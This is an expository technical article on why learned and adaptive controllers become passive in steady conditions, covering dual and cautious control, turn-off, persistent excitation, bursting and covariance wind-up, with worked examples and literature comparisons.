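# Safe exploration for learned controllers that become passive in steady environments

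## What does it mean for a learned controller to become passive?

A learned controller is a rule, with parameters that come from data, that turns measurements of a system into commands for it. The system is called the plant and may be physical or simulated. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2018) describes examples from the 1970s that ran a paper machine, steered tankers and controlled an ore crusher.

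A learned controller becomes passive when its actions are so small, repetitive or conservative that they no longer reveal what the plant, or the controller itself, can do. This usually happens in a steady environment, where targets, loads and disturbances stay nearly constant for long periods. Performance can look excellent until a load changes or a part wears, and the controller has to act on knowledge it stopped updating long before. Safe exploration means trying to collect such knowledge without doing damage.

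### The feedback loop and two kinds of learner

In a building's heating system, for example, the target might be a room temperature of 20 degrees. The controller compares the target with the thermometer reading and sets a valve. The plant is everything that responds to the valve: pipes, radiators and rooms. Disturbances, such as cold wind or an open window, also change the temperature. The thermometer measures the result and sends the reading back to the controller, which closes the feedback loop.

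A learning controller has a second loop around its feedback loop. In a teaching diagram from *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026), an identification block estimates a model from the plant's inputs and outputs, and a design block recomputes the controller from that model. The identification block receives only the signals that the feedback loop produces. If good control keeps those signals almost flat, they provide little information for estimating the model.

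The second loop need not run all the time. Ritschel describes two approaches. One is to identify the plant once, design a controller, and repeat both steps occasionally as the plant ages. The other is to combine identification and control while the plant runs. The same division exists in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy (its rule for choosing actions from observations) by trial and error, guided by a reward. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) distinguishes offline training, in a simulator or on stored data, from learning while operating in the real environment.

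A frozen controller, whose parameters stay fixed after training, retains what it learned through a quiet year, but it cannot detect that the plant has changed, and its behaviour outside its training conditions is an incidental result of training. A continuing learner can follow a changing plant, but its estimates are only as good as its recent data. Periodic retraining is between the two. If the new training data come from logs of steady operation, they have the same gaps as a continuing learner's data.

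### Three conditions that go by one name

Three different conditions can earn a controller the label "passive", and they call for different repairs.

One meaning is uninformative action, where the inputs are too small to improve the estimates. Ritschel calls the conflict behind this the fundamental paradox of adaptive control, since the control objective favours small signals and estimation needs large ones. The conflict is sharpest when the controller has to learn the effect of the input itself. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, points out that a controller can observe how a plant evolves on its own without acting, but has to use an input to study its effect. Many adaptive controllers rely on certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current estimates were exactly true. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*,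 describe the learning of these controllers as purely passive, because the controller never chooses an action for the information it might provide. In the worst case, uncertainty leads the controller to shrink its input, and the small input leaves the uncertainty in place, a loop that engineers call turn-off.

A controller can also become passive by using only part of its range. For example, a policy might keep a heating valve between 30 and 45 per cent open through a mild winter. The model may be quite accurate in that band, but nobody knows what the policy would command at fifteen degrees below zero, or whether the valve still opens all the way. Even a frozen policy, which has no estimates to lose, can be passive in this way, because its operators don't know how it would behave outside that band.

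The last is imposed restraint, where a constraint or a separate safety mechanism keeps the controller from using its full range of actions. One common mechanism is a safety filter, which checks each action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Yang and colleagues observe that the hand-designed constraints in these filters are usually too restrictive, which makes the resulting policies too conservative.

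Better-designed constraints do not always help. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the example of a device that heats up as it works. Each command earns reward and uses up some thermal headroom, and a worn device uses it up faster than a healthy one. Until the controller has evidence that the device is healthy, it must stay within the headroom of a worn one, which limits the sum of its squared commands. The evidence about wear grows with the same sum, so the heat constraint also limits how much evidence the controller can gather, however long it waits.

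The repair depends on which condition is present. A probing signal, which is deliberately added to the input to gain information, can fix uninformative action in a controller that is still learning. It does little if a downstream filter removes it, and it doesn't help a frozen controller until someone uses the data for retraining.

Passivity also has an older technical meaning in control theory, unrelated to the other three. A system is passive in this sense if it can never give out more energy than it started with plus what it has taken in since. A circuit of resistors, capacitors and inductors is one example. Engineers value the property because connecting two passive systems in a negative feedback loop produces another passive system, which makes stability easier to prove. A controller that is passive in this sense can still drive its actuators hard for long periods.

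### An integrator with unknown gain

A very small plant is enough to show how steady operation thins out the data. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the optimal controller for it, and Åström sets out the problem in full. The plant is

y(t+1) = y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1)

where y is the output, u the input and e random noise, independent from one step to the next, with mean zero and variance σ². An integrator keeps what it has. With no input the output stays where it was, apart from the noise, much as the level in a tank stays put while the pumps are off. The gain b is the distance that one unit of input moves the output. It is constant and the controller does not know it, possibly not even its sign. The task is to hold y near a target of zero, and the cost is the expected sum of y² over the run.

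The controller begins with a belief about b in the form of a normal distribution, with mean b̂ and variance P. After each step it compares the actual change in y with the change it predicted, b̂u, and corrects b̂ in proportion to the error. The variance P falls to σ²P/(σ² + u²P). Turned upside down, this update is easier to read:

1/P(t+1) = 1/P(t) + u(t)²/σ²

The quantity 1/P measures how precisely the controller knows the gain. Each step increases it by the square of the input divided by the noise variance σ², so an input of zero adds nothing. If σ² and P both equal 1, a single input of size 1 halves the variance P. An input of size 0.1 lowers it by about one per cent, and it takes a hundred such inputs to halve it.

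When the target is steady, a controller with a good estimate of b cancels each deviation as it appears, so y consists only of the latest noise, and the next input only undoes that noise. Each input's effect on the output is then about as large as the new noise that obscures it, so the controller still gains information about b, but slowly. If the target jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise, the controller would need an input about ten times the usual size, and that one step would provide about as much information about b as a hundred steady ones.

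If the gain never changes, the slow supply of information is eventually enough, because precision accumulates. Åström also allows for a gain that drifts randomly over time. Old data then lose their value, and the steady supply may not keep up with the drift. Information scales with the square of the input, so a controller that responds half as strongly gets a quarter of the information. Plants with several unknown parameters can fare worse, since steady operation may provide no data about some of them. Persistent excitation, the condition that rules this out, requires the signals to keep varying in every direction that matters.

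### Dual control

In the integrator, u appears in two equations because it both moves the output and sharpens the estimate of b. Feldbaum's *Dual control theory. I* (1960) was the first paper to build a named theory, dual control, on this double role. It opened a four-part series published in 1960 and 1961, and posed the problem of designing a feedback system that is statistically optimal when the controller must learn about its plant as it operates. Åström summarizes the idea as a rule that control should be "probing as well as directing".

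According to Klenske and Hennig, ordinary adaptive control takes account of past observations only, while dual control also takes account of future ones. In the integrator, this means treating the controller's knowledge as part of the system's state. The output y, the estimate b̂ and its variance P together summarise the whole history. Working backwards from the end of the run, a dual controller finds the input with the lowest total cost for each combination of these three numbers, including the benefit that a smaller P will bring later. A large input now may push y off target and still lower the total cost.

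Bar-Shalom and Tse later derived separate expressions for caution and probing in the optimal input. Caution holds the input back because its effect is uncertain, while probing enlarges or varies the input to reduce that uncertainty. The separate expressions let a designer weigh the value of an experiment against the resulting loss in control performance.

Feldbaum's formulation defines the optimal controller, but that controller can rarely be computed. Klenske and Hennig report that exact dual control is practically unsolvable for most plants, even those with linear dynamics, because every future observation changes the belief that later actions depend on. The integrator is one of the few cases small enough to solve numerically. Practical methods approximate the optimum or add probing to a simpler controller.

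### Exploration, regret and safe exploration

Reinforcement learning researchers call Feldbaum's two roles exploitation and exploration. Exploitation is acting on what the learner already knows. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal given current information but help the learner find out about its environment.

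Regret is the cost that a learner accumulates beyond that of the best controller that knows the plant. For the integrator, a controller that knew b would cancel every deviation, leaving an expected cost of σ² per step from unpredictable noise. The regret after T steps is therefore the learner's expected total cost minus Tσ². When regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average performance approaches that of the informed controller. Regret proportional to T means a persistent loss per step, and Saligrama proves that every safe controller incurs such a loss on the heating device. Doing nothing is worse in the integrator, where the output drifts and, if it starts at zero, the regret reaches σ²T(T−1)/2.

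In other plants, a controller can be right to do nothing. Rantzer simulated an unstable plant with two state variables and unknown input gains, run by a controller designed for the worst case. The controller stayed inactive for the first three time steps because exploration was not worthwhile in that region of the state space. It then randomised its input for one step and learned the gains quickly.

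Jia (2026), in *Sharp Critical Minimax Laws and No-Learning Thresholds in Continuous-Time Adaptive Control*, found the exact boundary below which never acting is the best worst-case policy for a continuous-time relative of the integrator, in which actions are penalized and the unknown gain has a known maximum size H. In the simplest scaled version, with one gain, unit noise and one unit of time, this policy is best exactly when H⁴ ≤ 1/2, or H is at most about 0.84. The plant then responds so weakly that the benefit of knowing its gain would not outweigh the penalty for the actions needed to learn it. Above the boundary, some experimentation lowers the worst-case loss.

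Passivity is a fault when the controller doesn't know something that would change its actions enough to make learning it worthwhile. Low activity alone doesn't show this, because harmless and harmful passivity can look the same in the records while conditions stay steady.

AI safety researchers took up safe exploration largely because they worried that systems would experiment too much, the opposite of becoming passive. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed it among five practical research problems on accidents in machine learning. Their example was a cleaning robot that may try out mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They noted that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger, because they choose actions at random or are optimistic about untried ones. They also noted that engineers usually hard-code safeguards, such as an override that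 makes a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground, but doubted that designers could anticipate every failure of a more complex system.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines the term more broadly, as minimising harm from an algorithm's learning process. As a caution, it cites accidents with self-driving vehicles in which US investigators identified the probable cause as inadequate safety measures around the technology, not directly its technical failures.

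Control researchers now state the requirement more strictly. Yang and colleagues require every intermediate policy, as well as the final one, to satisfy the constraints. Saligrama requires the guarantee to hold under every model of the plant that was plausible at the start. Methods differ in what they assume. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) distinguishes work in which the learner knows the safety constraint in advance from work in which it learns the constraint and has a safe fallback action in the meantime.

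A controller that hardly acts may meet all of these definitions, at least while its plant is stable and nothing changes. Yang and colleagues therefore also require that the region where the controller may safely act grow as the model improves, because a policy confined to a very small region is safe but cannot accomplish any task.

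## How does caution switch a controller off?

A controller can become confined to very small actions, even when no constraint requires them, if it chooses each input to minimise the expected error one step ahead and accounts realistically for its large uncertainty about the plant. Engineers call this method cautious control because it lowers the feedback gain when the parameter estimates are uncertain (Dey and Moore, 1997, *Risk-Sensitive Dual Control*).

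### The cautious input for the integrator

Take the integrator again, with an estimate b̂ of its gain and a variance P for that estimate. Let r be the change in output that the controller wants, which is the target minus the current output. If the controller applies an input u, the expected squared error after the step is

(r − b̂u)² + Pu² + σ²

The first term is the error that would remain if the estimate were exact. The second is there because any mistake in the estimate gets multiplied by the input, so a larger input makes the outcome less predictable. The third is noise, which no input can change. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the cautious input:

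u = b̂r / (b̂² + P)

Certainty equivalence leaves out the second term and gives u = r/b̂. The cautious input is this value multiplied by b̂²/(b̂² + P), a fraction that depends only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard deviation, √P. When the estimate is three standard deviations from zero, the cautious input is 90 per cent of the certainty-equivalent one. At one standard deviation it is half, and at a tenth of a standard deviation it is about 1 per cent.

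The allowance for uncertainty is only as good as the P it uses. Ritschel points out that the two rules coincide as P approaches zero, even if the estimate is wrong. Caution therefore doesn't protect a controller that is confident but mistaken.

The gain may also drift. If drift adds a variance q at each step, the update from the previous section becomes

P(t+1) = P / (1 + u²P/σ²) + q

Suppose b̂ = 0.1, P = 1, r = 1, σ = 1 and q = 0.02. The controller estimates that the gain is small and positive, but assigns a 46 per cent probability to the gain being negative. The table compares three inputs.

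| Rule | Input | Expected squared error after the step | Variance P after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No input | 0 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| Cautious | 0.099 | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 10 | 101 | 0.03 |

Cautious control is nearly the same as doing nothing here. It lowers the expected squared error by half a per cent, and the variance still rises, because the input removes slightly less than 0.01 while drift adds 0.02. The small input is the right choice for the next step alone. A larger one would help only in later steps, by improving the estimate, and the rule assigns no value to that improvement. Ritschel describes any learning under cautious control as accidental.

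### Why the loop closes

At the next step P is slightly larger, so the controller uses a smaller input for the same deviation and learns less. Substituting the cautious input into the variance update shows that one step always removes less than b̂²r²/σ² from the variance, however uncertain the controller is. In the example this limit is 0.01, half of what drift adds at each step. If the estimate stayed at 0.1 and the deviation at 1, P would keep growing by about 0.01 per step and the input would shrink towards zero.

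The limit contains the square of the estimated gain, so turn-off mostly affects plants whose gain is small or passes through zero. If the estimate were 1 and everything else stayed the same, the limit would be 1 and P would settle at about 0.18. Without drift, P would fall even when b̂ = 0.1, though a cautious controller would need about fifty steps to halve it. Ritschel therefore recommends cautious control for plants with constant or nearly constant parameters and advises against it for plants that vary over time.

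The limit also contains the square of the deviation, which allows the controller of an integrator to stop being passive. When the controller does almost nothing, noise accumulates in the output and the deviation tends to grow. For P to fall, the deviation has to exceed σ√q/|b̂|, which is about 1.4 when the estimate is 0.1 and about 14 when it is 0.01. The output eventually wanders far enough to require an informative input, but by then the controller may have performed badly for a long time. This recovery does not happen in a plant whose output stays at a constant, unsatisfactory level, because the deviation never grows.

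### Why certainty equivalence is no cure

The certainty-equivalent controller in the table learns the gain almost completely in one step, but that step can move the plant's output far from its target. If the true gain is 0.1, an input of 10 moves the output to its target, apart from noise. If the gain is 1, which is quite plausible given the controller's uncertainty, the same input overshoots by 9. If it is −1, the output moves by 10 in the wrong direction. In a simulation, good control follows the bad step, but on a real plant that step may break something. The controller also divides by the estimated gain, so its inputs grow without limit as the estimate approaches zero.

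Certainty equivalence doesn't guarantee that a controller stays active. If the controller estimates the gain as 10 when it is really 0.1, it applies a hundredth of the required input and the output moves 1 per cent of the intended distance. Such a small input also does little to correct the estimate.

A dual controller differs from both in counting the future value of information. Åström found that all three rules give the same input when the estimate is accurate. When the deviation is large, the dual input is close to the cautious one, presumably because an input that corrects a large deviation is informative anyway. When the estimate is poor and the deviation is moderate, the dual controller uses larger inputs than the cautious one.

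Åström also simulated the dual controller for about 4,000 steps on an integrator whose gain varied by a factor of ten and changed sign halfway through. No fixed feedback gain can control an integrator whose gain has an unknown sign, and a cautious controller is most likely to turn off when the gain is near zero. The dual controller had little difficulty. It began probing well before the gain changed sign and switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero.

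### From a 1971 report to helicopter vibration

The term "turn-off" dates back at least to 1971, when Wittenmark wrote the report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* at the Lund Institute of Technology. A year later, in *Caution and probing in stochastic control*, Jacobs and Patchell (1972) studied two simple problems with known solutions to see how reducing uncertainty and exercising control interact. They concluded that, outside the standard class of linear problems with quadratic costs, a control law may need extra terms to account for this interaction, which they described as caution and probing. The standard class needs neither term because, with known parameters and additive noise, the input does not affect how uncertain the outcome is, and certainty equivalence is optimal.

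Researchers then found turn-off in a model of a practical problem, helicopter vibration. A rotor shakes the airframe at multiples of its rotation speed. A controller can counter this by adding small, rapid variations to the blade pitch, a technique called higher harmonic control. Choosing these variations requires knowing how each one changes the vibration at each sensor.

Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis (1985), in *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon*, simulated a simplified linear version of this relationship with several inputs and outputs and constant but unknown parameters. They compared a cautious controller, a certainty-equivalent controller and a new dual controller over many random runs. The cautious controller often turned off. The dual controller corrected the numerator and denominator of the cautious formula, based on how sensitive the expected future cost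 was to the remaining uncertainty. It avoided both turn-off and bursts, and performed better than the other two controllers in statistical tests.

This result is more worrying than the integrator example because the parameters are constant, whereas drift kept the integrator's variance up. It also suggests that Ritschel's advice to use cautious control for constant plants has exceptions. Mookerjee (1988), in *Dual adaptive control*, reports that the parameter estimates for the same kind of model also converge slowly under cautious control. The integrator without drift behaves the same way, needing fifty cautious steps to halve a variance. Mookerjee and Bar-Shalom (1989), in *An adaptive dual controller for a MIMO-ARMA system*, extended the comparison to plants whose outputs also depend on their own past values. The cautious controller again turned off in many instances, while a dual controller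 that looked only two steps ahead avoided this.

*Comparison of Three Controllers Applied to Helicopter Vibration*, a NASA study by Leyland (1992), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Leyland simulated a four-bladed rotor with six accelerometers and at least 72 unknown coefficients, which changed randomly from one revolution to the next. With few exceptions, a deterministic controller, which treated its estimates as true, reduced vibration the most and was the most reliable. Leyland varied the weight that the cautious and dual controllers gave to uncertainty over several orders of magnitude, under poor initial estimates, fast drift and heavy measurement noise. In general, these controllers matched the deterministic one only as the weight approached zero, where all three are identical. An earlier study by Davis, which used a detailed rotor simulation, had found no apparent advantage for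 any of the three in steady flight.

Leyland's result deserves less weight than its number of test cases suggests. The cautious and dual controllers used one simplified description of uncertainty for all the outputs, and Leyland suspected that this was inadequate for coefficients that varied independently. The choice of plant may also have favoured the deterministic controller, which performed best. Leyland tried 17 random starting points and kept the one on which that controller achieved the largest initial reduction in vibration, to get a case where control made a clear difference. Mookerjee and colleagues averaged over many random runs, and their evidence that cautious controllers can turn off is fairly strong, at least for simplified models. It is less clear whether a designer should therefore prefer a dual controller to a well-tuned deterministic one, and all these comparisons were simulations.

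### Why the exact solution is rarely available

The obvious remedy is dual control, which minimises the cost over the whole run. For the integrator with constant gain and a target of zero, let V_T be the lowest expected cost when T steps remain. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the cost of a long run through the cost of a run one step shorter:

V_T(y, b̂, P) = min over u of { (y + b̂u)² + Pu² + σ² + E[V_{T−1}(y′, b̂′, P′)] }

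The first three terms are the cautious controller's criterion. The last term is the expected loss over the remaining steps, starting from the output, estimate and variance that will follow this input. This term gives rise to probing. It is absent at the final step, so the optimal input there is the cautious one.

With one step left, the minimum cost is y²P/(b̂² + P) + σ². With two steps left, the controller has to average this expression over every output and estimate that might follow each input it is considering, then choose the best input. The average has no simple formula, so from this step on the costs have to be computed numerically. The computer makes a table of costs for all combinations of output, estimate and variance, uses it to build the table for three steps, and so on.

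Åström's integrator stays manageable because rescaling reduces the three quantities to two, y/σ and b̂/√P. Most plants involve many more quantities. A plant with six unknown parameters has six estimates and 21 variances and covariances, or 27 numbers before counting the outputs. A table with ten values for each number would need 10²⁷ entries.

In *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, Cervin (1998) replaced the table with a small neural network for an integrator whose gain varies over time. The resulting approximate controller was not optimal, but it performed much better than the cautious and certainty-equivalent ones. *Adaptive dual control* (Wittenmark, 2002) describes another approach, which adds a term for the quality of the estimates to the cautious controller's cost function.

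### Incomplete learning

Turn-off is one case of a wider problem with greedy learners, which always take the action that looks best for the next step. Such a learner can settle on a wrong action whose results match its predictions. It then keeps taking that action and never collects the data that would show another is better. Economists call this incomplete learning. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1982 that certainty-equivalent control can settle on a wrong input in this way with positive probability.

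*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. A seller offers a product to one customer after another and sees only whether each one buys. The seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both models predict that half of the customers will buy, so whether a customer buys at that price gives no evidence about which model is true.

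The seller updates the probability q of the second model after every customer, then charges the price with the highest expected revenue. At q = 0.5, that price is about 0.92, and the probability of a sale is 0.575 under the first model and 0.525 under the second. Because these predictions are so close, one customer's decision moves q only to about 0.48 after a sale or 0.53 after a refusal. If q rises to 0.6, the price rises to 0.96 and the gap between the two predictions shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.02. At q = 2/3, the best price is exactly 1 and the gap is zero. Learning slows as q approaches this value, and Harrison and colleagues proved that q can never cross it when both models are linear.

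In this example, a seller who starts at q = 0.5 always gets stuck if the second model is true, because q would have to cross 2/3 to reach the truth. If the first model is true, the seller gets stuck with probability 0.5 and otherwise learns the truth. A stuck seller loses 6 to 8 per cent of the achievable revenue on every customer, indefinitely. In 10,000 simulated runs, the average loss equalled the ideal profit from 14.5 customers after 250 sales attempts and from 27.4 after 500, so it grew almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

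A price of 1 plays the same role here as an input of zero in the integrator, where every possible gain predicts the same output. But the cautious controller moves towards zero because uncertainty increases the penalty on input, while the seller moves towards 1 because 1 is a compromise between two plausible best prices. The seller also keeps making offers and sales throughout, so activity alone doesn't prove that a learner is still learning.

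Greedy choice does not always end this way. Harrison and colleagues also tried a pair of S-shaped demand curves for which the uninformative price is 0.95. The greedy price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changed, so it never came near 0.95. The seller identified the true model quickly, and the average loss levelled off at about 3.8 customers' worth of profit.

Andrew McLennan showed in 1984, as Harrison and colleagues recount, that even the best possible policy may settle on the uninformative price if the seller values future profit less than present profit, because the knowledge would arrive too late to be worth its cost. A seller with a long horizon who values future profit equally can avoid getting stuck at little cost. When Harrison and colleagues barred all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one in the linear example, the total loss levelled off at about seven customers'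 worth of profit, even over 10,000 sales attempts.

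## How much must the signals vary for learning to continue?

A controller can keep operating without learning. To keep learning, it needs signals that vary enough, and in enough different ways, to separate the effect of each unknown quantity from the effects of the others. Control engineers call this requirement persistent excitation.

### Persistent excitation

Many estimators treat each measurement as a weighted sum of unknown coefficients, plus noise. The weights are signals that the controller can measure, such as recent inputs and outputs. Engineers collect them in a vector φ, which they call the regressor. It is persistently exciting if there are positive constants T, α₁ and α₂ such that, for every time t,

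α₁ I ≤ ∫ φ(τ) φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ α₂ I, integrating from t to t + T

where I is the identity matrix. An inequality between matrices has to hold in every direction. For any vector w of length one, the integral of (wᵀφ)² over the window must lie between α₁ and α₂. The upper limit only rules out signals that grow without bound. The lower limit means that the regressor must have a substantial component along every direction at some time in every window of length T. A lively start-up does not count towards a window that begins an hour later.

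For the integrator with unknown gain, the regressor is the input u, so persistent excitation guarantees a minimum amount of new information about the gain in every window.

Once there are two unknown coefficients, the direction of the regressor matters. Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, use a regressor made up of the current input and the previous one. The input is a sum of three sinusoids for 2,500 steps and then stays at 1. The regressor then stays at (1, 1), so each new measurement gives only the sum of the two coefficients and no information about their difference, however long the plant runs.

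By the same reasoning, if a plant model has m unknown coefficients on its inputs and n on its outputs, the input needs m + n distinct frequencies. A constant counts as one because it keeps the regressor pointing in a single direction. A sinusoid counts as two because it and its delayed copy trace an ellipse, which spans a plane. Six unknown coefficients therefore require three sinusoids, while a steady set-point is enough for only one coefficient. White noise contains every frequency, so it is enough for any number of coefficients.

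Meeting the count does not guarantee fast learning. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) gives a guaranteed rate of convergence for a simple gradient estimator. When the signals are small, this rate falls with the square of their amplitude, as the integrator's supply of information does.

They also show that a set-point with enough frequencies does not guarantee fast convergence in an adaptive loop. Designers often check only the set-point because they can choose it but not the signals inside the loop. The strength of the resulting excitation, however, depends on the initial errors. The estimates still converge, but they may do so arbitrarily slowly if they start far from the truth. This also weakens the usual argument that an adaptive loop will tolerate disturbances, since that argument relies on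 exponential convergence from any starting point.

Learning a plant that never changes does not strictly require persistent excitation. Goel and colleagues give an example in which the regressor shrinks as 1/√(k+1) at step k, so the excitation fades. The variance of the estimate still goes to zero because the sum of the squared regressors grows without limit. But this sum grows very slowly. It takes about 12,000 steps to reach 10 and about 270 million to reach 20, and a drifting plant would have changed long before then.

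### How a quiet controller bursts

Without persistent excitation, estimates can wander while control looks perfect. Anderson described the consequence, bursting, in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985). A burst is a sudden temporary instability after a long quiet period. A plant with two unknown coefficients is enough to produce one:

dy/dt + c y = b u

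The controller estimates both coefficients and applies u = −k y + g r, where r is the set-point. It sets the gains to k = (d − ĉ)/b̂ and g = d/b̂ so that deviations would decay at rate d, the design bandwidth, if the estimates were exact.

At a constant set-point the output settles, so dy/dt is zero and the plant equation reduces to c y = b u. The data then determine only the ratio b/c. If b and c both equal 1, estimates of 0.5 for both fit the data as well as the true values do, and so do estimates of −0.1 for both. All these pairs lie on a straight line. Noise and small disturbances move the estimates along this line, and the data do very little to correct the drift.

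The feedback gain, unlike the fit, changes along this line. Substituting ĉ = b̂c/b into the control law puts the pole of the real closed loop at −bd/b̂. The pole is the rate at which a deviation grows, so a negative pole means that deviations die out. With b = c = 1 and d = 5, the loop changes as follows:

| Estimate of b and of c | Feedback gain k | Real closed-loop pole |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −5 |
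| 0.5 | 9 | −10 |
| 0.1 | 49 | −50 |
| −0.1 | −51 | +50 |

In the first three rows the output settles exactly at the set-point because g changes along with k, so an operator cannot tell these rows apart from the steady control error alone. The gain grows without limit as b̂ approaches zero, so a real loop, which always has some delay, would probably become unstable while b̂ was still positive. If the estimate jumps past zero, the feedback has the wrong sign. With a pole at +50, a deviation grows a thousandfold in 0.14 units of time.

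This growth supplies the missing data, because dy/dt is no longer zero and u and y no longer keep a fixed ratio. With both estimates at −0.1, the model predicts that a deviation will shrink at a rate of 5, while the real deviation grows at a rate of 50. The large prediction errors contain separate information about b and c, and the estimator moves both estimates back towards 1. The pole returns to about −5 and the output settles. The data then become uninformative again, and the estimates start to drift again.

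Prediction errors are not a useful warning of a burst. Goel and colleagues prove that, without noise, the prediction error of a least-squares estimator goes to zero whether or not the signals are persistently exciting. A small prediction error shows that the model fits the current operating condition, but every pair of estimates on the line fits that condition.

### Disagreement about the cause

Anderson attributed bursting to a lack of persistent excitation and recommended inputs with rich spectra. The reviewer of Anderson's paper objected that the adaptation algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich do not burst. Two later analyses disagree with Anderson's diagnosis in other ways.

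España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, found bursts in a loop that was persistently excited. Their plant has one unknown coefficient, a constant set-point and a constant disturbance, such as an actuator bias. A constant set-point has enough frequency content to identify one coefficient. Bursts do not occur if the set-point is larger in magnitude than the disturbance, but they can if it is smaller. If the two then have the same sign, España and Praly conjecture that the bursts give way to a regular oscillation. If they have opposite signs, bursting can continue indefinitely, and some solutions grow without bound.

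A smaller disturbance makes the estimates drift more slowly, so bursts come less often but still occur. An adaptive regulator normally works with both the set-point and the disturbance close to zero, where a slight change in either can switch the loop to a different kind of behaviour.

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, attributes bursts of large prediction error to the goal of estimation, which is to find the parameters that best fit recent data. The proof uses signals that vary in every direction but are so weak that the true plant and some wrong plant give almost the same output. A tiny disturbance can exactly cancel the difference, so the estimator converges to the wrong plant. The prediction error is then large when the signals return to their normal size. The size of the worst burst depends on the range of plants the designer considered possible and on the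 strength of the signals, and a smaller disturbance does not reduce it.

Tsakalis also simulated an adaptive controller through repeated cycles. In each cycle, the set-point varied weakly for 85 time units with a disturbance present, then stayed at 1 for 15 units with no disturbance. Large bursts appeared at the start of the 15-unit periods and did not disappear with time.

The three accounts disagree less than they appear to, because in each one the useful variation is too weak in some direction to outweigh the disturbance. Tsakalis's proof covers the worst case, but a random disturbance would rarely make the plant look like a different one for long. Unmodelled dynamics are more of a concern because they respond to the same signals as the plant and can produce this effect systematically. Anderson's remedy is still sound if the added variation is strong enough, but counting frequencies alone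 does not show whether it is.

### Covariance wind-up

Estimators for changing plants have to discount old data, and this discounting causes trouble when no new data arrive. The usual method multiplies the accumulated information by a forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, at every step. For the integrator with a noise variance of 1, the update becomes

1/P(t+1) = λ/P(t) + u(t)²

While the inputs are informative, the second term replaces what the discount removes. If the input is zero, P grows by a factor of 1/λ at each step, which engineers call covariance wind-up. Shin and Lee (2020) note in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* that exponential forgetting works well under persistent excitation but can suffer from wind-up without it.

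With a forgetting factor of 0.99, 500 uninformative steps inflate the variance about 150 times. With a factor of 0.9999, the same inflation takes about 50,000 steps. Goel and colleagues report that suitable factors typically lie between these two values and that designers find them by trial and error. For a controller that samples once a second, the inflation takes about eight minutes at 0.99 and fourteen hours at 0.9999, both short compared with a quiet season in a heating system.

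Suppose that P, the variance of the gain estimate, rises from 0.01 to 1.5 during a quiet period. Before the rise, a noise value of 1 that arrives with an input of 1 shifts the estimated gain by 0.01. Afterwards, the same noise shifts it by 0.6. A certainty-equivalent controller acts on the shifted estimate as if it were correct. A cautious controller reduces its input because the variance is higher. If its estimated gain is 1, its input falls from 99 per cent of the certainty-equivalent value to 40 per cent, so it collects even less information. Forgetting can therefore push a cautious controller towards turn-off even when the plant's gain has not changed.

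### Remedies that protect old estimates

The simplest protection is to stop adapting when the signals contain too little information. This prevents both the drift along the line and wind-up. España and Praly suggest freezing the estimates when the average correction falls below a threshold, which would indicate slow drift. They regard freezing as less likely to make matters worse than methods that keep adapting under altered rules. One such method, leakage, constantly pulls the estimates towards a default value, and they cite a case in which adding it caused bursts in a loop that previously had none.

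A dead zone stops the estimator from adapting only while the prediction error is below a threshold. In Tsakalis's simulation, where the disturbance never exceeded 0.5, a dead zone of 0.6 made the bursts considerably smaller. But it increased the average error, and the peak error was close to 2 during the periods when the set-point was 1. Tsakalis did better with a second estimator that used the data to narrow the range of plausible parameters. This limited the bursts and let the error go to zero once the disturbance stopped.

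Both methods need a bound on the disturbance in advance. In their example, España and Praly show that a dead zone is guaranteed to keep the estimate in the stable range only if it is at least as wide as the sum of the set-point and the disturbance. The controller would then ignore even some output errors larger than the set-point. A narrower zone will often work, but this isn't guaranteed.

Directional forgetting prevents wind-up by discounting old information only in directions where new information is arriving. In the example with the constant input, the estimator would keep updating the sum of the two coefficients and retain what it had learned about their difference. *Lyapunov-based adaptive deep system identification for approximate dynamic programming* (Makumi, Patil and Dixon, 2025) instead limits the variance directly. It slows forgetting as the estimator's gain approaches a chosen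 maximum, so that forgetting stops before the gain can exceed it.

None of these methods can detect a change in the plant that does not affect the data. Tsakalis describes how the true parameters may move during a quiet period in a direction that does not affect the prediction error, and how the error then bursts when the signals grow or change direction. He proves that for such plants the worst-case error remains large however slowly the parameters move, and that dead zones do not prevent it. This is the more serious limitation for a controller in a steady environment, where the main concern is often a worn valve or a fouled heat exchanger.

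### Adding a small rich signal

A probing signal brings in new information but causes some disturbance to the output. How much probing is worth that disturbance is a separate question from how much the plant's limits allow. Even a well-chosen signal may have little effect if it enters the loop in the wrong place.

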